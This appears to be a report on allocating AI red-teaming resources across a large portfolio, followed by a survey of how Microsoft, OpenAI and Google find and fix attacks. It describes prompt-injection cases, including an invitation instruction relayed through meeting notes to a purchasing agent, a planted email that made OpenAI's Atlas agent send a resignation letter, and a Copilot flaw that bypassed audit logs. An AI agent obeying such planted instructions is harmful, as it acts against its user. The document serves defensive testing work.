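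A search engine keeps copies of millions of web pages, and its crawler, the program that fetches them, can't visit every page all the time. Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that visiting all pages equally often keeps more of the copies current than visiting each page in proportion to how often it changes.

In one example, a web crawler can make one visit a day to either of two pages, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day. Visiting the fast page adds an expected 1/36 of a day in which the crawler's copy is up to date, because the page soon changes again. Visiting the slow page adds an expected 1/4 of a day, nine times as much.

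A second example has five pages and five visits a day to divide among them. The best division depends on whether the aim is to keep as many copies current as possible or to keep their average age low. A copy's age is how long it has been out of date, and is zero if it is current.

| Changes to the page per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best visits per day for the most current copies | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
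| Best visits per day for the lowest average age | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

For the first aim, the crawler should never visit the fastest-changing page. By the currency formula, this plan keeps 37.4% of the copies current on average, compared with 36.5% for equal visits and 31.7% for proportional ones. Equal visits therefore achieve most of the improvement over proportional visits, without requiring anyone to know how often each page changes.

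An organisation that wanted as many current expert results as possible would likewise stop sending experts to its fastest-changing systems. That would be risky if untested changes accumulate, because ten months of changes usually raise more concerns than one day's. Average age is then a better measure, because it gives more weight to long neglect. It slightly favours the fast-changing systems.

Zhang and Esposito reach a similarly moderate answer from a different model, in which reliability drifts continuously. If sampling error is small compared with the drift, the best interval between evaluations is

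h* = √(2c / (κq))

where c is the cost of an evaluation, q is the rate of drift and κ is how costly it is to be wrong about the system's reliability. Because of the square root, a system that drifts four times as fast needs testing only twice as often. One where mistakes cost nine times as much needs testing three times as often.

The crawler examples treat all pages as equally important, but an outdated test result for a payment agent matters more than one for a lunch-menu chatbot. *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* (2002) proposes a measure closer to harm, called embarrassment, which is how often a user clicks on a search result and finds that it is incorrect. In the two-page example, the only visit should go to the fast page if an outdated copy of it would do more than nine times as much harm as an outdated copy of the slow page. A payment agent that changes every fortnight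 could easily meet that condition.

An expert may also miss failures, whereas a crawler gets a perfect copy on each visit. Organisations can control how often their own systems change, but a search engine can't control how often a newspaper publishes. If developers grouped a system's 24 yearly changes into quarterly releases, the result of an expert's test just after a release would stay current for three months, or 25% of the year instead of 4%.

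The organisation also has better information about what has changed. The basic crawler model assumes that pages change at known average rates, but the crawler detects each change only by visiting the page. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) extends the model to include unreliable signs that a page has changed. Testers get such signs from change logs, prompt fingerprints and model update alerts, so they can send an expert when a system seems to have changed instead of following a fixed rotation.

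### When it helps to sort systems into groups

Most plans for dividing tests start by sorting systems into risk tiers. Software engineers have studied a similar idea called partition testing, which divides a program's possible inputs into groups and tests some from each, instead of choosing inputs at random. *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) compares how well the two methods detect faults.

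In *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (1995) summarise their main positive result, that partition testing is more effective than random testing if the groups are equal in size and testers take the same number of inputs from each. Later work extended this to groups of different sizes, as long as the number of tests in each group is proportional to its size.

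The advantage can be very small. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, describe the counterintuitive result of earlier comparisons, that partitioning adds little to random sampling, and look for the conditions under which it should do better. An example with AI systems shows why the benefit depends on what the testers know. Suppose 5 of 200 systems have a severe failure that an expert would be certain to find. Testers sort the systems into two groups of 100, and all five happen to be in group A. With 20 tests, the chance of finding at least one of the five is:

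| How the testers divide 20 tests | Chance of finding at least one failure |
|---|---|
| At random among all 200 systems | 41% |
| 10 in group A and 10 in group B | 42% |
| 15 in group A and 5 in group B | 56% |
| 5 in group A and 15 in group B | 23% |

Sorting the systems into groups and dividing the tests equally between them gains almost nothing over random testing. Testers gain much more by concentrating on the group that contains the failures, but they lose more if they choose the wrong group. Giving 15 tests to one group and 5 to the other beats random testing only if testers choose correctly more than about 55% of the time.

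The analogy fails because these results measure the chance of finding at least one failure, regardless of severity. A payment agent may belong in the highest tier because its failures would be expensive, even if careful development has left it with few. Testing the highest tier first could therefore find fewer failures than testing at random and still prevent more harm. The theory also suits software testing in which each test needs so few resources that testers can run many in every group, whereas with 24 engagements some groups may get only one or none.

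*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* models a trade-off similar to the one between coverage and depth. A tool that analyses a program more thoroughly can choose more effective tests, but the analysis takes time that the tool could have spent running simpler ones. Similarly, an expert who spends half an engagement studying one payment agent can design better tests for it but has less time to test other systems.

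### Estimating what testers haven't found

Testers can also use the results they already have to decide whether to continue testing a system. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method for this from ecology. If an ecologist catches many insects and most of the species turn up only once, there are probably many more species to find. Böhme applied the idea to fuzzers, programs that feed large numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it fail. If f₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test will reveal a new behaviour is about

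f₁ / n

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will take a new path through the code is the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs so far. Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new path on the next input was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The expected time to find a new path had risen from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

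The fuzzer never made the library crash. A crash would be a new behaviour, so, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, the estimated chance that the next input will show a new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance that it will expose an error.

Suppose an automated attacker makes 10,000 attempts on each of two assistants. On the first, 3 kinds of failure appear exactly once, so finding another new kind should take about 3,300 more attempts. On the second, 25 kinds appear exactly once, so finding another should take about 400. If the two assistants' failures are equally harmful, the second should get the next hours of testing.

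Böhme criticises OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, for giving each project roughly the same amount of time. Some projects stop producing anything new after a few hours, while others continue for days.

Dividing tests unevenly among AI models can reduce both the number of tests and their cost. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ranked language-model agents by having them play games, and chose which matches to run next instead of giving every pairing an equal number. Adding 16 new models took 81,636 games and cost $639,100, compared with 223,160 games and $1.81 million under equal allocation. None of the 15 unchanged models moved by more than one place in the ranking.

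The savings may be smaller for red teaming. Once it is clear that one model plays better than another, further games between them add little, but a system that has resisted 1,000 attacks could still have a severe failure.

The method from ecology also fits AI attacks imperfectly, because its estimates apply only to attacks the testing tool can try. If an attacker model writes only English emails, the estimate can fall almost to zero without covering attacks in Polish or in attachments.

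The estimate's meaning also depends on who produces the tests. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to reports from users who try software before its release, so it estimates how likely a new user is to run into an unknown fault. When a fuzzer or an attacker model produces the tests, it estimates only how often that program would find something new.

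Their estimate, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of individual samples, so a manager could not rely on it as a guarantee.

Adaptive testing causes a more serious error because the estimate assumes that each test is an independent draw from the same distribution, but an adaptive attacker becomes more likely to find some failures as it learns. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers that learn in this way. The fuzzer might need to run orders of magnitude longer before the risk fell to the estimated level.

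The estimate can also be too high, because new behaviours often appear together. If one long session with an agent reveals ten behaviours for the first time, the standard method counts ten behaviours seen once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) instead counts the test runs that contain behaviours seen once, so the session counts once. On eight programs, the median error of this estimate was a fifth of the standard estimate's. A tester who used the standard estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much testing time as one who used the new estimate.

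Both errors could affect an automated attacker that runs long sessions and learns from them. The estimate is therefore more reliable for comparing systems that the same tool has tested in the same way than for deciding whether a system is safe enough. It also becomes less useful after a material change to a system.

### Dividing 24 engagements among 200 systems

An organisation could combine these ideas as follows, assuming that only ten of its 200 systems could do severe harm:

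| Group | Expert engagements per year | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|
| High tier (10 systems) | 10, one for each system | Daily |
| Middle tier (50 systems) | 3, chosen by test results and changes | Weekly |
| Low tier (140 systems) | 2, split into 20 one-day reviews | Monthly |
| Shared components | 4 | In the systems that use them |
| Reserve for urgent changes | 5 | As needed |

To set the tiers, the organisation must consider who might attack each system and what a failure could do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends this kind of structured threat modelling because red teaming takes many resources. It also notes that AI red teams often neglect threat modelling.

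For systems that an organisation builds itself, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates each agent as low, medium or high risk on 12 questions. These include how many people a failure could affect, whether the agent directs other agents, and whether harm could build up over several sessions. On the number of people affected, an assistant that serves one employee scores low and one open to the public scores high.

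Each high-tier system gets one engagement a year, ideally just after a large release. If a high-tier system changes every fortnight, the expert's results will be out of date for most of the year, so the expert should spend part of the ten days turning them into automated tests. The organisation could also slow the system's releases or require human approval for its most dangerous actions.

The four shared components might be the language model with its standard filters, the email connector, the search component and the service that grants permissions. If 150 systems use the same model, one serious weakness in it could affect all of them, and examining the model separately in each system would take 150 engagements. An expert can instead examine the model once, inside a real application such as the email assistant, and pass on any successful attacks for the team to try in other systems.

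Even if tests find no problems in a shared component, the systems built on it may still be vulnerable. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls for tools that follow vulnerabilities across system boundaries and identify risks from how components interact. For example, the permission service might grant exactly the access a developer requested, but the developer might have requested far too much.

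A regular rotation makes little sense in the middle tier, because three engagements a year would take almost 17 years to reach all 50 systems. The team can instead choose systems where automated tests keep finding new kinds of failure, or systems with unusual changes on record. In the low tier, two full engagements would cover only two of the 140 systems, while the same 20 days would allow one-day reviews of 20.

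The size of the reserve depends on how often urgent changes arrive. If an average of three a year need an expert, and they arrive independently, more than five will arrive in about 8% of years. Years with only one or two are much more common, so the team should release unused reserve engagements to the middle tier as the year goes on.

The automated schedule totals 7,930 runs a year, compared with 73,000 if every system were tested daily. Teams would also run the tests that each change requires. For a low-tier system that changes once a month on average, monthly tests keep the result current about 63% of the time. Daily tests would bring this close to 100%, but each run can produce findings that someone has to read.

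More testing helps only if developers act on the findings. In Zhang and Esposito's model, an evaluation has no value if developers would make the same repairs whatever it found. More testing is likely to help when developers deal with each finding as it arrives, but an organisation with a backlog of findings probably needs more developers to fix problems before it needs more tests.

The plan would not work for an organisation with 40 high-tier systems, since 24 engagements, however divided, couldn't cover even those. The organisation would have to hire more experts, retire some systems, or remove enough permissions to bring some of them down a tier.

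### Systems in the wrong tier

A tiered engagement plan can fail badly if the tiers are wrong, because it deliberately gives most systems little attention. A system's owners usually know it best, but they may prefer a low tier because it means less testing and fewer delays. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a scoring system for AI agents at banks. The business owner rates the possible harm from 1 to 10, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign. The score also depends on how freely the agent acts and how dangerous its tools are.

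The cap on how much tools add to an agent's score prevents the number of tools alone from raising the agent's tier. This makes sense for an agent with 30 ways to look up the weather. But a score based on adding up tools would miss a dangerous combination, such as reading outside email and sending files, unless someone also raised the rating for possible harm.

The one-day reviews can find systems that were wrongly placed in the low tier. Suppose 14 of the 140 low-tier systems belong in a higher tier, and a reviewer always recognises them. Twenty reviews of randomly chosen systems would find at least one of the 14 about 90% of the time, while two full engagements would do so only 19% of the time. The systems have to be chosen at random, because those that owners suggest or testers already suspect would not show how common mistakes are in the rest of the tier.

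Even if all 20 reviews confirm the low tier, up to 18 of the 140 systems could still be in the wrong tier, at 95% confidence. If the reviews find mistakes, the cause of the mistakes may be more useful to know than the number. For instance, if two systems are in the wrong tier because developers added a connector after the original rating, the team can check every other low-tier system that has gained a connector since it was rated.

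### Low-risk systems that become dangerous when connected

A system's tier can also become wrong when another system starts to use its output. Suppose an assistant that writes meeting notes reads calendar invitations from outsiders. It can't send or buy anything, so it belongs in the low tier. Another team then builds an agent that reads the notes and orders whatever the attendees agreed to buy. An outsider can now hide an instruction in an invitation, and it may pass through the notes and cause the agent to place an order. The notes assistant now belongs in a higher tier, even though nobody has changed it.

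Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that conventional model risk management at banks doesn't cover agents that each pass their own tests but cause harm together. They suggest recording the portfolio as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. If an agent fails a test, the organisation follows the arrows and blocks everything that depends on it. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six other agents and left ten running. The simulation's rules guarantee this result, so it illustrates how a graph can limit the response to the agents that a failure could reach, but doesn't show how well the method would work at a real bank.

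The same graph can correct the tiers. A failure spreads forwards along the arrows, from the notes assistant to the purchasing agent. The importance of testing spreads backwards, because an agent that can spend money makes everything it relies on more important. If t(i) is the tier that system i would have on its own, its corrected tier is

t*(i) = max { t(j) : j = i, or j uses i's output directly or through other systems }

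With 200 systems there are 19,900 possible pairs, far more than anyone could test. But if each system passes its output to two others, the rule requires recording only 400 connections. The rule depends on developers declaring every connection, and they may miss some, such as a spreadsheet that one agent writes and another happens to read.

Applied strictly, the rule could put most of a closely connected portfolio in the high tier, and the tiers would no longer help anyone decide what to test. The organisation can prevent this by adding controls between systems. If the purchasing agent accepts only an item number and a quantity from the notes, and a person approves every order, a hostile invitation can do much less damage. The notes assistant can then stay in a lower tier as long as the approval step remains, so the inventory should record that its tier depends on that step.

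## How do organisations with many AI systems test them in practice?

The imaginary organisation in the previous section had 24 expert engagements a year for 200 systems, or about one for every eight. Microsoft publishes enough figures for a rough version of the same calculation, and its experts test a much smaller share of its releases. OpenAI and Google publish less about how much they test, but both have explained how they turn a newly discovered attack into a fix for a product that changes constantly. Nearly all of these accounts come from the companies themselves, which report how many tests they ran more often than what the tests found.

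### How Microsoft divides the work

Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, first tested older kinds of machine-learning system. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who launched the team, recalls in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that its existing attacks did not work on large language models. The team had to rebuild its tools and rethink its methods after GPT-4 arrived.

According to SC Media, 45% of the 100-odd products the team had tested by October 2024 were applications and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots. About three quarters of the products were therefore built around a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that the testers had come to rely heavily on PyRIT, but Microsoft still maintains that nobody can automate red teaming entirely. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that the team now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist.

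The team also works much faster now than its long-run average. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) counts 67 operations in 2024, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 100 in 2025. If each operation still covers about 1.25 products, as it did up to October 2024, the team now tests roughly 125 products a year, up from an average of about 26. At that pace it could test each of 200 systems once in about 19 months, rather than the seven or eight years implied by the older figures.

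Most of Microsoft's AI releases still get less attention than a red-team operation:

| Kind of attention | What triggers it | Who does the work | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review | A planned generative AI product or feature | Product team, with guidance from central experts | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Sensitive Use review | Possible serious effects on people's rights, safety or life opportunities | Office of Responsible AI and the product team | Over 450 in the same period |
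| Red-team operation | A new or high-impact technology or risk | Central AI red team | More than 100 in 2025 |

If the red team tests 125 products a year, that is about 5% of the number that went through pre-release review. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different twelve-month periods and because some operations test models, which many products may share. The reviews also cover only part of Microsoft's portfolio, since the company claims to have more than 500,000 agents running internally.

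A pre-release review may not include an attack on the system. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about the planned release, and software uses the answers to direct them to the relevant requirements. Product teams then assess their own systems, using tools and guidance from the central experts. Microsoft has added quality checks to this process. These checks matter because a wrong answer could subject a dangerous product to less demanding requirements than it needs. Microsoft does not publish how often the checks find a mistake.

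Microsoft's central red team concentrates on the systems with the highest risk. In 2024 these included every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service and every model in the Phi series, according to Microsoft. The company's Sensitive Use programme instead covers systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Nearly a quarter of the 1,900 cases submitted to the programme since 2019 arrived in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or systems with similar autonomy, and nearly 30% involved systems that Microsoft had built for particular customers.

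Over the past year, Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms that have general red teaming expertise, and with eight outside firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance, arguing in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no single internal team can have all the necessary expertise, languages and regional knowledge.

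The alliance began with gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. One of them, a research group at New York University, received $25,000 for its existing work on language models, according to NYU (2026). The gifts are unrestricted, and Microsoft has not asked the labs to test its products in return, so the gifts do not add testers to its programme. Microsoft is separately building a network of specialists who can take part in red-team operations.

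### Three products on their way to release

Copilot Cowork, an agent much like the email assistant in earlier sections, can send emails with attachments, schedule meetings and carry out other tasks in a user's work account. Its ability to act triggered a Sensitive Use review, in which the reviewers and the AI red team identified jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful content and unreliable behaviour as the main risks. The product team then built and ran its own tests for these risks.

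Microsoft reports that the tests found "a higher degree of resistance", but gives neither an attack success rate nor a baseline for the comparison. To limit the damage from a successful attack, Microsoft gives Cowork only its user's permissions and has it ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's first instructions already gave permission. An employee who starts by telling Cowork to answer routine messages may have given up that check. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

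Microsoft put far more human effort into testing Copilot Health, which answers health questions using people's medical records and data from wearable devices. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries assessed it, as did members of the public. Clinical and safety experts helped design large-scale automated tests, and the team ran red-team exercises on unusual cases. Microsoft released Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States in May 2026. The company has not published how many unsafe answers the clinicians found, or how many remained at release.

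Testers first attacked the third product, the image generator MAI-Image-1, without filters, then turned the filters on and tried again with Microsoft's own attack prompts and a public benchmark. In a separate review of child safety, they found that the model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless images.

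Microsoft then used what it had learned to build an automated test platform for the next version, MAI-Image-2. People also reviewed more than 2,000 of the new model's images and found that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful. That could mean 2 images or 20, so customers can't use it to compare MAI-Image-2 with a rival product or with the next version.

### From a discovered attack to a retrained agent

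OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for new prompt injections and trains the browser's agent to resist them. It covers only this one product, an agent that reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf.

The search relies on an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which works out how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

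In one of OpenAI's examples, the attacker planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that the attacker can also get the agent to carry out harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in external reports.

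When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, giving priority to attacks the agent currently fails to resist. Engineers also use the records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can put it through the same process. By 22 December 2025, OpenAI had rolled out an agent retrained through this process to all Atlas users.

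OpenAI did not say how long the fix took. It also published no success rates from before or after the update, so it is unclear whether the new agent resists the whole class of attack or only attacks similar to those in its training. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested, which included training against known attacks.

OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Fortune (2025) reports a similar warning from Brave, another browser company, whose research found that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, which limits what a hijacked agent can reach. The company also advises them to give the agent specific tasks and check its confirmation requests.

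### Google's catalogue of attacks

Google has a similar problem because Gemini works inside Gmail, Docs and other Workspace applications. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes four ways Google finds new attacks. Its human red team and its automated tools both find them, outside researchers report them in return for rewards, and staff look for more in public reports and on social media.

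Google's security staff reproduce each new attack and check whether they already know about it. They then classify it by technique and impact, assign it to an owner and record it in a single catalogue. A program generates variants of the attack, and the team keeps some of these out of training to test the finished defence.

Google can make the fastest fixes by changing central settings to require a user's confirmation, clean up suspicious links, restrict which tools Gemini may use in sequence, or block a particular pattern of text. Retraining the models that detect attacks takes longer, and Google also trains Gemini to ignore hidden instructions. Blocking a text pattern may fail as soon as an attacker rewords the message, but it can offer some protection while Google retrains the models.

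Google then simulates attacks on several Workspace applications, using the same test material with and without the new defence, so any difference should come from the defence, apart from random variation between runs. Gavish reports that training Gemini in this way has reduced the success rate of attacks without making it less efficient at ordinary work, but doesn't say how large the reduction was. The post's one figure is a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic attack data, which measures how much test material Google produces and could rise without users becoming safer.

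Google has published more evidence that replaying old attacks is not enough. Its 2025 report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes adaptive attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Including past versions helps testers tell whether a higher success rate comes from a weaker model or a better attack. According to SecurityWeek, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. Google then used attacks from its automated system to train Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind (2025) says it automated this work partly because models change quickly and looking for weaknesses by hand is slow.

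### Organisations that use other companies' models

OpenAI and Google can retrain their models when they find a weakness. A bank or public agency that buys a model usually can't, so it has to restrict what its application can do, add a filter, or ask the supplier for a fix. Pete Bryan, technical lead of Microsoft's AI red team, told CSO Online that model providers cannot solve this problem for their customers. He said customers need to be able to test for themselves, even if they have no specialist red team.

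A company can also be responsible for a failure that involved no attack. CSO Online reports that Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers, and that the airline ended up in court after a customer relied on it. The model's supplier could not have tested the chatbot's answers against the airline's refund rules without a copy of them.

Microsoft now has rules for its own use of other companies' AI applications. By its account, a team reads the developer's documentation, checks whether the planned use is sensitive or prohibited, and records the application in a central register. The team then assesses the risks of its particular use, prepares an incident plan, monitors the application after release and, where appropriate, reports problems to the developer. Releases may begin with a pilot.

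Microsoft's four examples of AI in its own workplace and websites all use Microsoft products, so they are weak evidence of how well the rules work with other companies' products. One is an agent that answers customers' questions about products and prices on Microsoft's websites. Its team releases changes in stages, runs automated tests of accuracy and safety, and halts deployment if the results fall below a set standard. Another answers more than 1,000 licensing questions a week from a selected set of documents. The published accounts of all four describe measures such as pilots, monitoring and human review, but none mentions a red-team exercise on the tool as deployed.

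Smaller suppliers have begun to advertise continuous testing too. In May 2026, ASAPP, which sells AI agents for customer service, announced a testing programme that runs on Promptfoo. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* reports the company's claims that it tests continuously for more than 50 types of vulnerability and tracks the attack success rate for each model update. ASAPP's security chief also claims the system finds and fixes weaknesses automatically in real time. The announcement includes no attack success rates, so a customer cannot tell from it whether any update made the agents safer. ASAPP presents its automated graders as a way to minimise human bias, but models used as graders also make errors.

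US federal agencies have at least had an outside assessment, the Brookings review that found many incomplete risk records. An agency may have tested a system without reporting the test, but the public and other agencies using the same product cannot learn from it until someone completes the record.

### Sorting, fixing and retesting

Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, according to Microsoft, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. It is unclear whether all 11,000 concerned AI, so the ratio may not show how strictly the centre sorts AI reports. The company does publish how it classified the cases:

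| Classification | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability | 28.0% |
| Information disclosure | 21.3% |
| AI-derived harm | 13.0% |
| Not a safety harm | 7.4% |
| Could not reproduce | 4.5% |
| Eight other kinds of security problem | 25.8% |

In nearly 40% of the cases, or about 240, Microsoft found no vulnerability, found no safety harm or could not reproduce the problem. All of these had passed the first round of sorting. They came from outside researchers and other sources as well as from testing, so an automated tool could have a very different rate of false alarms. Microsoft attributes the 28% partly to uncertainty about what its published severity rules cover. Those rules determine what counts as a failure, so changing them could alter the figures even if the products stayed the same.

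A report that staff can't reproduce may still describe a real weakness, since an attack might work only once in 100 tries, as Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO Online.

Someone then has to fix the confirmed findings. Google assigns an owner to each new attack in its catalogue. At Microsoft, product teams fix what the red team finds, so the red team can find problems faster than those teams fix them. A weakness in a shared model may affect many products whose owners cannot change the model.

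Neither Microsoft, OpenAI nor Google gives the size of its backlog or its average time to fix in these accounts. If an organisation keeps up with its findings, a simple formula connects the two:

average wait = open findings / findings closed per week

With 200 open findings and 20 closed each week, the average wait is ten weeks. A system that changes every month would go through two or three versions before its developers fixed a typical finding. Suppose cheaper tests then raise new findings from 20 a week to 30, while developers still close 20. After a year there would be 720 open findings, and a new one at the back of the queue would wait 36 weeks. Fixing the most severe findings first would shorten the wait for a data leak but lengthen it for less urgent problems.

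Every fix also needs another test and may have side effects, as the stricter filter on MAI-Image-1 did. Microsoft recommends several rounds of attack, measurement and repair, so that an attack takes more resources than it is worth to the attacker. It has released tools for this work, including RAMPART, which IT Brief UK says turns red-team findings into repeatable tests.

Realistic test environments are harder to supply than attacks. Google can use one set of test material for Gmail and Docs, but its customers' mailboxes, files and sharing settings all differ. Copilot Cowork runs with its user's permissions, so the same successful prompt injection could expose a few notes in one account and a company's payroll in another. Microsoft can test the product before release, but only customers can test it with their own permissions and data, and many have no one to do so.

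### Have these programmes reduced harm?

None of these companies has shown that its testing led to fewer incidents. Google reports a reduction in the success rate of attacks, which may or may not mean that fewer users come to harm. OpenAI describes a vulnerability it found and fixed, but does not report how many attacks on Atlas users succeeded before or after the update.

Microsoft says that every incident in 2024 involved malicious use, and that none resulted from a malfunction or from ordinary use. This claim covers only problems serious enough for Microsoft to classify as incidents, and the company does not say how many there were. For 2025, it reports figures for cases instead of incidents, so readers cannot tell whether incidents became more or less common.

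Outsiders still find problems that a large internal programme has missed. Researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log that Microsoft's customers rely on. A separate internal system had recorded the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence that the flaw had harmed customers, and repaired the log. The case is unusual because the company published both the failure and its response.

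Better incident counts would still be hard to interpret. Reports can rise because a product has more users or because researchers pay it more attention. Comparing products that experts tested with products they did not test would also be misleading, because companies send experts to the riskiest ones. Those products could have more incidents than the rest even if the testing prevented many. A company could avoid this bias by randomly choosing some of its medium-risk systems for expert testing and comparing them with the others. But severe incidents may be so rare that even a company as large as Microsoft would need years to see a clear difference.
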